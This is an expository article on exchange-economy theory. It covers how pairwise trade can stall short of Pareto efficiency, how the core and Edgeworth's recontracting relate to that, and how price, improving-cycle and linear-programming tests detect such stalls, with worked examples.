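# When Trade Between Pairs Stops Short: Pairwise Optimality, Larger Coalitions and the Core

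## Exchange economies, coalitions and the core

An exchange economy is a model of trade without production, in which traders start with stocks of goods and can swap them but cannot make more. Traders who deal only two at a time can miss some of the gains from trade. Suppose a grower has apples, a baker has bread and a dairyman has cheese. Each has some use for his own good, but the grower would much rather have bread, the baker cheese and the dairyman apples, and none of them wants the remaining good. No two of them will trade, because one of the pair would have to give up a good he can use for one he doesn't want. But all three gain if the grower gives his apples to the dairyman, the dairyman gives his cheese to the baker, and the baker gives his bread to the grower.

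In *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, Goldman and Starr (1982) give a numerical example of this kind and define what it means for small groups to have no remaining gains from trade among their members.

### Holdings, preferences and gains from trade

An exchange economy has n traders, i = 1, …, n, and m goods, j = 1, …, m. Trader i's endowment, ωᵢ, lists the nonnegative quantity of each good that the trader owns before any trade. An allocation x = (x₁, …, xₙ) gives each trader i a bundle xᵢ, and the bundles add up to the total endowment, Σxᵢ = Σωᵢ. Trade changes the allocation but not the endowments.

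A utility function uᵢ represents trader i's preferences by giving a higher number to a better bundle. The marginal rate of substitution (MRS) of good j in terms of good k is the rate at which the trader would give up k for a little more j. It equals the marginal utility of j divided by the marginal utility of k.

In a small example economy with two goods, Ann owns one divisible apple, and Bob and Cal own 10 nuts each. Ann's utility from a apples and b nuts is a + b, so her MRS is 1 nut per apple. Bob and Cal both have utility 5a + b, so each would trade up to 5 nuts for an apple. If Ann trades her apple to Bob for 2 nuts, her utility rises from 1 to 2, Bob's rises from 10 to 13, and Cal's stays at 10.

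That sale is a Pareto improvement, a reallocation that makes at least one trader better off and none worse off. An allocation is Pareto efficient if it admits no Pareto improvement, and the allocation after the sale passes the test. The three utilities now add up to 25, which is the most that 20 nuts and one apple can yield here, since a nut adds 1 to anyone's utility and the apple adds at most 5. Any further Pareto improvement would have to push the sum above 25. (Adding up utilities is only a device for the proof. Efficiency involves no comparison of one person's welfare with another's.)

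After the sale Ann's MRS is still 1 and Bob's is still 5, but they have no further profitable trade because Ann has no apple left. Different rates of substitution are therefore not enough for a profitable trade. Trader i can profitably buy a little of good j from trader h in exchange for good k when i's MRS for j in terms of k is higher than h's, i has some k to give, and h has some j to sell. Zero holdings can violate the last two conditions, and this prevents profitable trade between any two of the grower, the baker and the dairyman.

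Prices give another way to describe a state of rest. Supporting prices for an allocation are prices at which no trader wants to trade further. A Walrasian equilibrium must meet a stricter condition. It consists of prices and an allocation such that each xᵢ is the best bundle trader i could buy with the value of the endowment ωᵢ, and supply equals demand for every good. In the example, the equilibrium price of an apple is 5 nuts. At that price Ann wants to sell, and Bob and Cal are just willing to buy. This price also supports the allocation that Ann and Bob reached by trading at 2 nuts, since nobody there wants to trade at 5. But that allocation is not a Walrasian equilibrium of the original economy, because Ann's endowment is worth 5 nuts at that price and she ended up with 2.

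### What a group has now, and what it started with

A coalition is any group of traders, from one person to all n, who can reallocate goods among themselves. Goldman and Starr call an allocation pairwise optimal if no two traders can make a Pareto improvement by trading their current holdings. It is t-wise optimal if the same is true of every group of up to t traders. Pairwise optimality is the case t = 2, and Pareto efficiency is the case t = n. The condition gets harder to satisfy as t rises because it must hold for larger groups as well as all the smaller ones.

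A coalition blocks an allocation if its members could all do better by redistributing their own endowments among themselves. The core is the set of allocations that no coalition blocks. The redistribution starts from the goods the members owned before any trade, even if trades have since taken place.

| Condition | Which groups | What each group may redistribute |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise optimal | every pair | its members' current holdings |
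| t-wise optimal | every group of up to t | its members' current holdings |
| Pareto efficient | all n traders together | everything |
| In the core | every group from 1 to n | its members' endowments |

Most of what follows depends on the last column, as the apple sale shows. After Bob buys the apple for 2 nuts, Ann has 2 nuts, Bob has the apple and 8 nuts, and Cal has 10 nuts. No pair can improve on this by trading what it now holds. Ann and Cal, for instance, have only nuts. But starting from their endowments, Ann could have sold Cal the apple for 4 nuts, which would leave Ann with a utility of 4 instead of 2 and Cal with 11 instead of 10. Ann and Cal therefore block the allocation, even though it is efficient.

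The core of this economy leaves no room for bargaining over the price. Ann and either buyer can reach a combined utility of 15 from their endowments, and the three utilities can never add up to more than 25. If one buyer gets more than 10, Ann and the other buyer have less than 15 between them, so they can block by trading with each other and sharing the gain. Neither buyer will accept less than the 10 he started with, so both must end with exactly 10. That leaves Ann at most 5, and she must get all of it, since with any less she and either buyer could block. These utilities are the result of selling the apple at the Walrasian price.

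Every Walrasian allocation is in the core. If each member of a coalition preferred some other bundle to their Walrasian one, that bundle would cost more at the equilibrium prices than that member's endowment, because otherwise the member would have bought it. Together, the preferred bundles would then cost more than the coalition's total endowment, so the coalition could not obtain them by redistributing what its members own.

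### When "all gain" and "some gain, none lose" come to the same thing

A Pareto improvement needs only one person to gain, while blocking, as defined above, needs every member of the coalition to gain. HET Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract*, a reference page on the history of economic thought, uses a weaker definition of blocking, in which no member loses and at least one gains, and notes that others require every member to gain.

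The two versions agree if goods are divisible, utilities are continuous, and every trader always prefers more of every good. Suppose a reallocation benefits one member of a group and hurts nobody in it. That member can share a small part of the new bundle among the others. By continuity, if the part is small enough, the member is still better off than before the reallocation, and everyone else is strictly better off as well.

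Without those assumptions the two can differ. Suppose Dee has an apple and a nut and cares only about apples, while Eli has a nut and cares only about nuts. Giving Dee's nut to Eli is a Pareto improvement. But Dee already has the only apple, so nothing can make her better off. On the strict definition, then, no coalition blocks the starting point, and the core contains an inefficient allocation. Indivisible goods raise the same difficulty. The stall in the opening example does not depend on these problems. Goldman and Starr point out that the worthless goods in their version could have small positive values and the pairs would still be unable to trade.

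Under the standard assumptions, two short arguments connect the core with efficiency.

*Every core allocation is efficient.* If an allocation were inefficient, some reallocation would make everyone better off. The coalition of all n traders owns the entire stock, so it could carry out that reallocation and would therefore block the original allocation.

*Every efficient allocation is in the core of the economy that takes it as the endowment.* If a coalition could redistribute its members' goods among them so that they all gained, everyone else could keep what they had, and the result would be a Pareto improvement.

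The first argument works because holdings and endowments add up to the same totals for the group as a whole, so the distinction between them disappears. The distinction remains for smaller groups, where the second argument is the useful one. Applied to coalitions of at most t members, it shows that an allocation is t-wise optimal exactly when no coalition of up to t traders would block it if it were itself the endowment. Goldman and Starr also make this connection. Each round of completed trades therefore in effect starts a new economy, with new endowments and a new core.

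### Contract and recontract in 1881

Edgeworth worked out the idea of the core in *Mathematical Psychics* in 1881, and HET Website credits Martin Shubik with reviving it under that name in 1959. Edgeworth described it in terms of contracts. People make a contract when they act with the consent of those affected. Some of them recontract when they drop that contract and make another without the consent of the rest. For example, an auctioneer has a contract with the last bidder but recontracts when a higher bid comes in. The field of competition is everyone willing and able to recontract about the goods in question.

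In this vocabulary, a settlement is a contract that its parties cannot all agree to change. A final settlement also survives recontracting within the field. For the two-trader case, Donzelli (2011), in *The Law of Indifference, Equilibrium, and Equilibration in Jevons, Walras, Edgeworth*, equates the settlements with the Pareto efficient allocations and the final settlements with the core.

Edgeworth's simplest case is Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday, with x the wage and y the labour. Write P(x, y) for one man's utility and Π(x, y) for the other's. They will agree to keep adjusting the terms as long as some small change benefits both, and they stop where every change that helps one hurts the other. At such a point

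(∂P/∂x)(∂Π/∂y) − (∂P/∂y)(∂Π/∂x) = 0,

which, where the derivatives are not zero, amounts to the two men having the same MRS. Edgeworth named the set of these points the contract curve. He was careful to call the equation necessary and not sufficient, since it can also hold at points where both men would gain by moving in the same direction. The final settlements are the stretch of the curve on which neither man does worse than he would with no contract at all. Any point on that stretch will do, so the bargain between two people is indeterminate. For three or more parties Edgeworth used the same test with everybody's consent required: one party's utility must be as high as it can be without lowering anyone else's. That is efficiency for the whole group and not merely for each pair in it.

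He then added a second employer and a second worker to see the effect of competition. At some points on the contract curve, one member of the side doing well out of the bargain can leave the other and make a deal with both members of the opposite side that all three prefer. Those three form what is now called a blocking coalition. A large later literature on core convergence covers what happens to the final settlements as the number of traders grows.

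The theory includes coalitions of three, yet one of Edgeworth's four conditions for a perfect field is that any individual can contract with another independently of third parties, and he treated production that needs "three at least to each bargain" as an imperfection. Another condition helps to reconcile pairwise contracts with larger coalitions, because it lets a trader hold contracts with many people at once. The baker in the opening example could agree to take apples from the grower for bread and, before anything changes hands, agree to pass the apples on to the dairyman for cheese. The baker would not want either contract by itself, but together they have the same result as the three-way ring.

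### Why the "Edgeworth process" is not recontracting

Two different trading processes are named after Edgeworth. In recontracting, deals are provisional, and any coalition may cancel them and start again from its endowments. Green (1974) models this as a sequence of counterproposals in *The Stability of Edgeworth's Recontracting Process*. In the Edgeworth process, deals are final, and trade continues as long as some group can gain by exchanging its current holdings.

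The second name came much later. Negishi (1962), in *The Stability of a Competitive Economy*, a survey of how markets might reach equilibrium, credits it to Hirofumi Uzawa and states the rule that trade takes place if and only if at least one individual can gain by it and nobody loses. Negishi contrasted this with Walras's procedure, in which prices are announced and revised, and nobody trades until supply equals demand. Negishi's version of the Edgeworth process also has market prices, and what each trader gives up must be worth as much as what he gets. Fisher (1989), in *It Takes t\*, to Tango*, also has coalitions trade at current prices. The broader sense of the term drops the prices but keeps the rule that completed trades are final.

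Uzawa (1989), in *On the stability of Edgeworth's barter process*, a reprint of work from 1962, traces the process to Edgeworth's discussion of Alfred Marshall's theory of barter. Marshall had imagined two people swapping apples for nuts a few at a time, at changing rates. In 1891 Edgeworth drew this as a broken line of successive barters and showed that the end point depends on the path as well as on the initial holdings.

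The label may not suit trade among many people. Donzelli finds three readings of the trading process in Edgeworth's writings on two traders: they may trade piecemeal and keep what they get, they may only talk until they agree, or they may meet repeatedly under the same conditions, with contracts that expire each time. For more than two traders, Edgeworth retained only the last two. In 1904 he described them as two kinds of haggling. Buyers and sellers can rehearse their bargains before carrying any of them out, or employers and workers can agree on work for a day and meet the next morning with the same dispositions as before. Either way, everyone returns to their original endowments, so Donzelli considers Uzawa's and Negishi's versions unfaithful to the original. He seems to be right about the history, but the name is still in use.

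In the apple economy, Ann can end up with anything from 1 to 5 nuts if deals are final, depending on whom she meets and how well she bargains. With recontracting, she gets 5 nuts, because at any lower price the disappointed buyer can offer her a little more. Both procedures reach an efficient allocation in this example, but Donzelli notes that final deals between pairs do not guarantee efficiency when there are more than two traders.

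## Testing whether a trading process that has stopped is efficient

When trade between pairs has stopped at a pairwise optimal allocation of divisible goods, we can test whether the allocation is efficient by looking for supporting prices, which prove that it is, or for an improving cycle, which proves that it is not. An improving cycle is a ring of traders who could all gain if each passed a good to the next. Goldman and Starr's example is small enough to run both tests by hand.

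### Three traders and no willing pair

Call the traders Fay, Gus and Hal, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the amounts of the three goods that a trader holds.

| Trader | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Utility function | Utility now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2x₁ + x₂ | 3 |
| Gus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2x₂ + x₃ | 3 |
| Hal | 1 | 0 | 1 | x₁ + 2x₃ | 3 |

Each trader has one unit of a favourite good, worth 2 per unit, and one unit of a second-best good, worth 1. The remaining good is worthless to them, and they have none of it.

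Fay and Gus can't trade with each other. Gus would like Fay's unit of good 2, which is worth twice as much to him as to her, but apart from good 2 itself he can pay only with good 3, which she has no use for. Fay would also like more of good 2, but she could pay only with good 1, which is worthless to Gus. Gus and Hal can't trade either, because Hal values good 3 more than Gus does but can offer only good 1, which Gus doesn't want. Finally, Hal and Fay can't trade because Fay values good 1 more than Hal does but can offer only good 2, which he doesn't want.

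Suppose all three now trade at once. Fay gives an amount ε of good 2 to Gus, Gus gives ε of good 3 to Hal, and Hal gives ε of good 1 to Fay. Each gives up something worth ε to them and gets something worth 2ε. They can continue until the second-best goods run out, at ε = 1. Fay then has both units of good 1, Gus both units of good 2 and Hal both units of good 3, and each one's utility has risen from 3 to 4. This allocation is efficient because there are six units of goods and nobody values any unit at more than 2, so the three utilities cannot add up to more than their current total of 12.

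As Goldman and Starr note, the worthless goods can have positive values, and these need not be very small. Suppose each trader values the formerly worthless good at δ per unit, and Gus offers Fay q units of good 3 for each unit of good 2. He gains if q is below 2, and she gains if δq is above 1, so both can gain only if δ is above 1/2. The other swaps open to Fay and Gus need an even higher δ, and by symmetry the other two pairs have the same threshold. So even if each trader's third good is worth half as much as the second-best one, no pair can trade, while the three-way exchange still takes everyone from 3 to 4.

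### Looking for supporting prices

A trader with a linear utility function is content at given prices if all the goods he holds yield the same utility per unit of money and the goods he doesn't hold yield no more. Fay holds goods 1 and 2, so she is content only if 2/p₁ = 1/p₂, which means p₁/p₂ = 2. For the same reason, Gus needs p₂/p₃ = 2 and Hal needs p₃/p₁ = 2. The product of these three ratios must be 1, because the prices cancel, but the three conditions together would make it 8. So no prices support the allocation, and it is inefficient.

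For any two of the traders, some list of prices suits them both. At prices of 4, 2 and 1 for the three goods, Fay and Gus are both content with what they hold. Hal isn't, because he could exchange a unit of good 1, worth 1 to him, for four units of good 3, worth 8 to him in total. With linear utilities, pairwise optimality means that every pair has prices that suit them both, whereas efficiency requires a single list of prices that suits everyone.

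After the three-way trade, such a list exists. If every good costs 1, Fay gets two units of utility per unit of money from good 1, one from good 2 and none from good 3, so she is happy to hold only good 1. Gus and Hal are happy with what they have for the same reason.

An allocation with supporting prices is efficient, by the same argument that shows Walrasian allocations are in the core. At those prices, anyone who gained from a Pareto improvement would have a more expensive bundle, and nobody else would have a cheaper one, because anyone who could get an equally good bundle for less could spend the difference on something better. The new bundles would then cost more in total than the old ones, which is impossible because they contain the same goods.

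The converse, that every efficient allocation has supporting prices, needs more assumptions. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) treat the two directions together as the standard characterisation of efficiency when goods are divisible and preferences are convex, meaning that an average of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Standard proofs of the converse often assume that everyone consumes some of every good, which would exclude the example of Fay, Gus and Hal. *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020) removes that restriction for concave utility functions made up of linear pieces, of which linear utilities are the simplest case, under a mild assumption that people want more.

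### Looking for an improving cycle

The absence of supporting prices proves that a better allocation exists, but traders can't tell from this alone which trades to make. They can find such trades by looking for an improving cycle, a ring of traders who can all gain if each gives some good to the next person and receives a different good from the previous one. Each member's ratio is the value of a unit of the good received divided by the value of a unit of the good given, using that member's own utility function. If the product of these ratios around the ring is above 1, everyone in the ring can gain.

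In the stalled example, Fay receives good 1 and gives good 2, so her ratio is 2/1. Gus and Hal also have ratios of 2, so the product is 8. Rescaling anyone's utility doesn't change the product, because each ratio compares two of the same person's values. Changing the units of the goods doesn't change it either, because each good is received once and given once.

All three people can gain from trade even if one ratio is below 1. Suppose Gus values good 2 at only 1/2, so his ratio falls to 1/2 and the product to 2. Still, no pair can trade to mutual benefit, and Gus would now lose from a one-for-one exchange. But Fay can give Gus 1 unit of good 2, while Gus gives Hal only 0.4 units of good 3 and Hal gives Fay 0.7 units of good 1. Fay then gains 0.4, and Gus and Hal gain 0.1 each.

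Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing*, give a general rule for the amounts to trade. (They use the inverse ratios, so their improving cycles have a product below 1.) If a ring of L traders has the product Q, each trader passes on goods worth a fraction 1/Q^(1/L) of what he receives, by his own valuation. This fraction is below 1 whenever Q is above 1, so everyone gains, and the amounts are consistent around the whole ring. If someone would have to give more than he has, all the amounts can be scaled down in proportion. With Q = 8 and L = 3, the fraction is 1/2, which gives the original one-for-one exchange.

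A ring can also consist of two people. In an example by Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, Alice has a farm, Bob has a car, and they share a house. Alice values the farm, house and car at 4, 2.5 and 1, and Bob values them at 1.25, 2 and 5. If Alice gave Bob part of the farm for more of the house, the product would be (2.5/4) × (1.25/2), or about 0.39. Their other possible swaps have lower products, so the allocation is efficient. If Alice valued the house at 25, the first product would be about 3.9 and they should trade.

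Pairwise optimality rules out only rings of two with a product above 1. That is enough for efficiency when there are two people, as Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi point out, but with three or more, a longer ring with a product above 1 may remain. Efficiency requires that no such ring of any length exists, though only rings up to a certain length need to be checked.

The ratios are undefined if the good someone gives up is worthless to him, because the denominator is then zero. So the tester first has to check that nobody holds a good he has no use for while someone else wants it. Any pairwise optimal allocation passes this check, because handing over such a good would be a Pareto improvement for the pair.

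### Why exactly one of the two searches succeeds

Supporting prices rule out improving cycles. Each person in a ring holds the good he gives away, so at supporting prices that good yields him at least as much utility per unit of money as the good he would receive. The value to him of the good received, divided by the value to him of the good given, is therefore at most the ratio of their prices. Around a ring the price ratios multiply to 1, so the value ratios multiply to at most 1.

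It is harder to show that prices exist whenever there are no improving cycles. Splitting a complicated reallocation into rings and checking each one separately does not always work. Ostroy and Starr (1974), in *Money and the Decentralization of Exchange*, prove that a reallocation can be split this way if it balances, meaning that there are prices at which each trader's deliveries and receipts have equal value. In their example with three traders and three goods, all priced at 1, the planned changes in holdings are (8, −7, −1), (−3, 9, −6) and (−5, −2, 7). These changes are the sum of one ring of three, in which everyone passes on 4 units, and three separate swaps between pairs, of 1, 2 and 3 units. One can find the rings by starting with someone who gives up a good, following the good to someone who receives it, then following a good which that person gives up, and continuing until the path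 meets itself. One then subtracts as large a ring as possible and repeats the process. But a reallocation can be an improvement without balancing at any prices, and even when it does balance, some of its rings may hurt their members.

Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi avoid these difficulties by constructing weights. If vᵢⱼ is the value that trader i puts on a unit of good j, they look for positive weights λᵢ on the traders' utilities such that only traders with the highest λᵢvᵢⱼ hold good j. If such weights exist, the current allocation maximises the weighted sum of utilities. Any Pareto improvement would increase that sum, so there can't be one. The highest weighted value of each good can then serve as its price. At these prices, every good that trader i holds gives them value 1/λᵢ per unit of money, and no other good gives them more.

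If trader i holds good j and trader h also values it, h's weight can be at most vᵢⱼ/vₕⱼ times i's weight, since otherwise the good should go to h. One can give the first trader a weight of 1 and each of the others the tightest limit that any chain of these comparisons produces. This is the same as finding shortest routes through a network, with multiplication in place of addition, and it works unless some loop makes the route shorter each time around. The stalled example has such a loop. Fay holds good 2, which Gus values twice as highly as she does, so his weight can be at most half of hers. Hal's can be at most half of Gus's, and Fay's at most half of Hal's, so Fay's weight would have to be at most an eighth of itself.

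Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so an improving cycle becomes a loop with a negative total (−3 in the example, using base 2). Standard methods such as the Bellman–Ford algorithm find these loops. With n traders and m goods, the running time grows at most in proportion to nm(n + m). For 100 traders and 1,000 goods, that expression is 110 million, which is little work for a computer.

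*Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) had already used the ring argument for goods alone. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi extended the full test to mixtures of goods and burdens, where a trader can take over part of somebody else's burden in exchange for something. *Fair Orientations* (2026) adapted this test to problems in which each item may go only to certain people.

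### The same test as a linear programme

A linear programme maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and standard software can solve very large ones. Let yᵢⱼ be the amount of good j that trader i would have after a reallocation. Write Tⱼ for the total amount of good j and ūᵢ for trader i's current utility. The programme is:

- maximise ΣᵢΣⱼ vᵢⱼyᵢⱼ
- subject to Σⱼ vᵢⱼyᵢⱼ ≥ ūᵢ for every trader i
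- and Σᵢ yᵢⱼ = Tⱼ for every good j, with no yᵢⱼ negative.

The test is to find the largest total utility the traders can reach without making any of them worse off. The current allocation satisfies the constraints, so this maximum can't be below the current total. If the maximum equals the current total, the allocation is efficient. If it is higher, the solution is a Pareto improvement, and subtracting current holdings from it gives the missing trade. For Fay, Gus and Hal, the current total is 9 and the maximum is 12, and the solution is the three-way exchange at its full size. Weighting the traders' utilities by any positive numbers would give the same answer about efficiency, although it might lead to a different improvement.

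Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with one variable for each constraint of the first. If the first has a solution, so does the dual, and their optimal values are equal. Here the dual has a price pⱼ for each good and a number aᵢ ≥ 0 for each trader:

- minimise Σⱼ pⱼTⱼ − Σᵢ aᵢūᵢ
- subject to pⱼ ≥ (1 + aᵢ)vᵢⱼ for every trader and every good.

If the current allocation is efficient, the dual solution satisfies pⱼ = (1 + aᵢ)vᵢⱼ whenever trader i holds some of good j. The numbers 1 + aᵢ are then the weights λᵢ, and the pⱼ are supporting prices. *Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets* (2024) uses this argument for a market where each person must also receive exactly one unit of goods in total. The version above drops that requirement.

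The tester has to compare the optimal value with the current total, because a solver will produce dual prices even when the current allocation is inefficient. In the stalled example, prices of 2 for every good and aᵢ = 0 for every trader solve the dual, with a value of 12. These prices support the allocation after the three-way trade. At the current holdings, all three traders would want to exchange their second-best good for their favourite.

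The gap between 9 and 12 depends on how the utilities are scaled, so it is a poor measure of how bad the stall is. Chambers and Echenique discuss a measure that doesn't depend on scaling, Gérard Debreu's coefficient of resource utilization. It is the smallest fraction of the economy's goods that could, if well distributed, keep everyone at their current utility. With a fraction ρ of every good, Fay, Gus and Hal could each have 2ρ units of their favourite good and a utility of 4ρ. Each has a utility of 3 now, so ρ = 3/4, which means the stall wastes as much as throwing away a quarter of every good.

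### Corners and the rule about equal rates

The usual shortcut is to check whether all traders have the same marginal rates of substitution. This works for smooth convex preferences if everyone holds some of every good. At a corner, where a trader holds none of at least one good, the check can rule out an efficient allocation or pass an inefficient one.

At the stalled allocation, each pair of traders has only one good in common. A tester who compares rates only between goods that both traders hold therefore has no rates to compare and will find nothing wrong. A tester can also make the opposite mistake and reject an efficient allocation because the rates differ, as Ann's and Bob's did after the apple sale. Goldman and Starr consider corners normal because most people don't consume most goods, especially if goods that differ in date, place or quality are counted separately.

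An allocation at a corner can also have many different supporting price lists, so rejecting one list doesn't prove that the allocation is inefficient. After the three-way trade, prices support the allocation as long as none of p₁/p₂, p₂/p₃ and p₃/p₁ is above 2. Prices of 4, 1 and 1 fail, because Fay would sell good 1 to buy good 2, but prices of 1, 1 and 1 work. Proving inefficiency requires showing that every list fails, and a single improving cycle is enough to show this.

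### Replacing curved utilities with linear ones

Most utility functions are not linear, because people value additional units of a good less as they get more of it. Goldman and Starr therefore linearise each trader's utility function, replacing it with a linear one that has the same marginal utilities at the trader's current holdings. For a good the trader doesn't hold, they use the marginal utility of a first small amount.

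The linear version does not show how much to trade. Suppose Fay's utility is 2 ln x₁ + ln x₂, and Gus and Hal have the corresponding functions for their own favourite and second-best goods. The marginal utilities at the stalled allocation are 2, 1 and 0 as before, so the improving cycle is the same. If each trader passes on ε units, Fay's utility changes by 2 ln(1 + ε) + ln(1 − ε), which is highest at ε = 1/3, where it is about 0.17. As ε approaches 1, the linear programme's solution, her holding of good 2 approaches zero and her utility falls without limit. The traders should stop at ε = 1/3, where each has equal marginal utilities for the two goods they hold and equal prices support the allocation.

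The link between efficiency and prices doesn't depend on linear utilities. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) gives an example with three units of each of two goods and two consumers, whose utilities are 2 log x + log y and log x + 2 log y. With equal weights on the two utilities, the best allocation gives the first consumer 2 units of x and 1 of y, and the second consumer 1 unit of x and 2 of y. The dual is no longer a linear programme, but minimising it still yields prices. In this example the two goods have equal prices, at which each consumer would choose their allocated bundle.

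Goldman and Starr prove that if the linear version is efficient, the actual economy is too. They assume that utility functions are smooth, preferences are convex, and everyone would like a little more of at least one good. The result fails without convexity. Suppose two people each have one unit of each of two goods, and both have the utility function x₁² + x₂². All their marginal utilities are 2, so the linear version is efficient. But they prefer extremes to mixtures. If one takes all of good 1 and the other takes all of good 2, each person's utility rises from 2 to 4.

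If the linear version has an improving cycle in which every value is positive, the actual economy is inefficient too, because the actual gains from small enough trades are so close to the linear ones that everyone in the cycle still gains. This can fail when a good's marginal utility is zero. Suppose Ivy has one apple and one nut, and her utility from a apples and b nuts is 2a − a² + b. Jon has one apple and cares only about apples. Ivy's marginal utility of apples is 2 − 2a, which is zero at one apple, so in the linear version she could give hers to Jon without losing any utility. But actually giving up a tenth of an apple would lower her utility by 0.01, and Jon couldn't compensate her, because she already has all the nuts and exactly as many apples as she wants. The allocation is therefore efficient even though its linear version is inefficient.

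This allocation has no supporting prices either. If apples have a positive price, Ivy will want to sell a little of hers to buy nuts, and if they are free, Jon will want more of them than he has. So it too fails the price test even though it is efficient.

Goldman and Starr's condition excludes such cases. It requires that if a good has zero marginal utility for a trader at the current holdings, the trader could lose any amount of it, with everything else unchanged, and be no worse off. Ivy's apple violates this requirement. Under the condition, the actual economy is efficient exactly when the linear one is, and exactly when supporting prices exist. Goldman and Starr also mention other sufficient conditions, including a minimum level of wealth for each trader, which would help here too. If Jon had a few nuts, he could give Ivy 0.02 nuts for a tenth of an apple and both would gain. The original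 allocation would then be inefficient, as the linear version implies.

### When the tester doesn't know the utilities

So far the tester has known everyone's marginal utilities. Chambers and Echenique suppose instead that a planner has only a record of some of each person's purchases and the prices they faced. If someone bought one bundle when another was affordable, the planner can infer that the first is at least as good for that person. The planner can infer more by assuming that preferences are convex and that people want more.

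Their main theorem is that some increasing, concave utility functions that fit the records make an allocation efficient if and only if no other allocation, using no more of any good, is provably better for someone and provably at least as good for everyone else. The proof again uses linear programming duality, with the unknown supporting prices as variables, and the condition is practical to compute. An allocation that fails this test is inefficient, but passing shows only that it could be efficient.

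Chambers and Echenique use an example with two people and two goods to show how weak a pass can be. There are no records for the first person. The second person's purchases show that she prefers (1, 3) to (0, 4) and (3, 1) to (4, 0). One allocation gives the first person (1, 0) and the second (0, 4). It can be efficient only if the first person prefers a unit of good 1 to a unit of good 2, since otherwise they could swap one unit for one unit, making the second person better off and the first no worse off. Another allocation gives them (0, 1) and (4, 0), and it can be efficient only if the first person has the opposite preference. Each allocation passes the test by itself, but they can't both be efficient.

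Without prices, the planner can infer even less. Chambers and Echenique cite a result by Bachmann that data on endowments and holdings alone can essentially never show that an allocation is inefficient. Everyone might have the same linear utility function, which would make every allocation efficient. If Fay, Gus and Hal all valued each of the three goods at 1 per unit, no trade from the holdings at which they stalled could make one of them better off without making another worse off.

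## Reading from who holds what whether two-party trade is enough

The price test and the cycle test both require everyone's marginal utilities, which are much harder to observe than what people own. But for some patterns of ownership, knowing who holds what is enough to show that a pairwise optimal allocation is efficient, whatever the traders' preferences. Trout Rader showed in 1968 that it is enough if one trader holds some of every good. Feldman's *Bilateral trading processes, pairwise optimality, and Pareto optimality* (1973) showed that it is also enough if every trader holds some of the same valued good. Goldman and Starr extended both results to larger trading groups and to economies where holdings overlap only in part.

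We say that pairs suffice for a table of holdings if every pairwise optimal allocation with zeros in the same places is efficient. The sizes of the positive entries don't matter, because a trader with any amount of a good can offer a little of it. Even if pairs don't suffice for a table, an allocation with those holdings may be efficient. For example, after their three-way trade, Fay, Gus and Hal each hold a single good that nobody else has, and their allocation is efficient. The grower, the baker and the dairyman have the same pattern of holdings, but their allocation is pairwise optimal without being efficient.

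The proofs use the marginal utilities vᵢⱼ at current holdings. As before, they assume that preferences are smooth and convex and that Goldman and Starr's condition on zero marginal utilities holds. They also assume that each good has value to at least one person.

### One trader who holds everything

Let Una be a trader who holds some of every good, and set each good's price equal to her marginal utility for it. Una has no reason to trade at these prices, since every good gives her one unit of utility per unit of money at the margin. The prices are all positive, because if a good were worthless to her, she could give hers to someone who values it, and the allocation would not be pairwise optimal. Likewise, nobody else holds a good that is worthless to them, since they could give it to Una.

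Now take any other trader i, a good k that he holds, and any other good l. He has k to offer, and Una has l. As they can't both gain from such a swap, l must be worth no more to him in terms of k than it is to her:

vᵢₗ / vᵢₖ ≤ pₗ / pₖ, or equivalently vᵢₗ / pₗ ≤ vᵢₖ / pₖ.

At Una's prices, then, each good he holds gives him at least as much utility per unit of money as any other good. He can't gain by trading at these prices, and neither can anyone else, so the prices support the allocation and it is efficient.

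The argument uses only deals with Una. In an economy of n traders, it is enough that no gains remain in the n − 1 pairs that include her, even if the other traders never meet one another.

Suppose Una joins Fay, Gus and Hal at their stalled holdings. She brings one unit of each good and values every good at 1 per unit. The other three still can't trade with each other, but Fay can give Una 1 unit of good 2 for 0.9 units of good 1. Gus can then give her 1 unit of good 3 for 0.9 units of good 2, and Hal can give her 1 unit of good 1 for 0.9 units of good 3. Fay, Gus and Hal each gain 0.8, and Una ends up with 0.1 units more of each good than she brought.

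### One good that everyone holds

In Feldman's case, all the traders hold the same good, c. The supporting prices come from how much c each trader would give up for other goods.

1. Everyone values c. At least one person does, and anyone who didn't could give that person some.
2. Let c have a price of 1. For every other good k, let pₖ be the highest value of vᵢₖ / vᵢ꜀ among all the traders, which is the most that anyone would pay in c for a little more k.
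3. Everyone who holds k has this same highest rate. If a holder's rate were lower than someone else's, that other person, who has some c, could buy a little k at a price between the two rates.
4. So every good that trader i holds gives him vᵢ꜀ units of utility per unit of money, and no other good gives him more. The prices support the allocation.

To illustrate the theorem, suppose Fay, Gus and Hal each receive 1.5 units of silver, which they all value at 1 per unit. Their holdings are no longer pairwise optimal. For example, Fay would pay up to 2 units of silver for a unit of good 1, and Hal would sell his for anything above 1 unit.

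Flåm (2013), in *Reaching Market Equilibrium Merely by Bilateral Barters*, traces the trades when each payment is 1.5 in silver. Gus buys Fay's unit of good 2, Fay buys Hal's unit of good 1, and Hal buys Gus's unit of good 3. In each sale, the buyer pays 1.5 for a good worth 2 to them and the seller gives up a good worth 1 to them, so both gain 0.5. Each trader buys once and sells once, so each ends up better off by 1 with the same amount of silver as before. The three goods have moved exactly as in the three-way trade. The supporting prices are now 2 for each of these goods and 1 for silver, although every sale took place at 1.5.

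They don't need much silver. With 0.015 units each, they could trade 0.01 units of a good at a time and reach the same result after 100 rounds.

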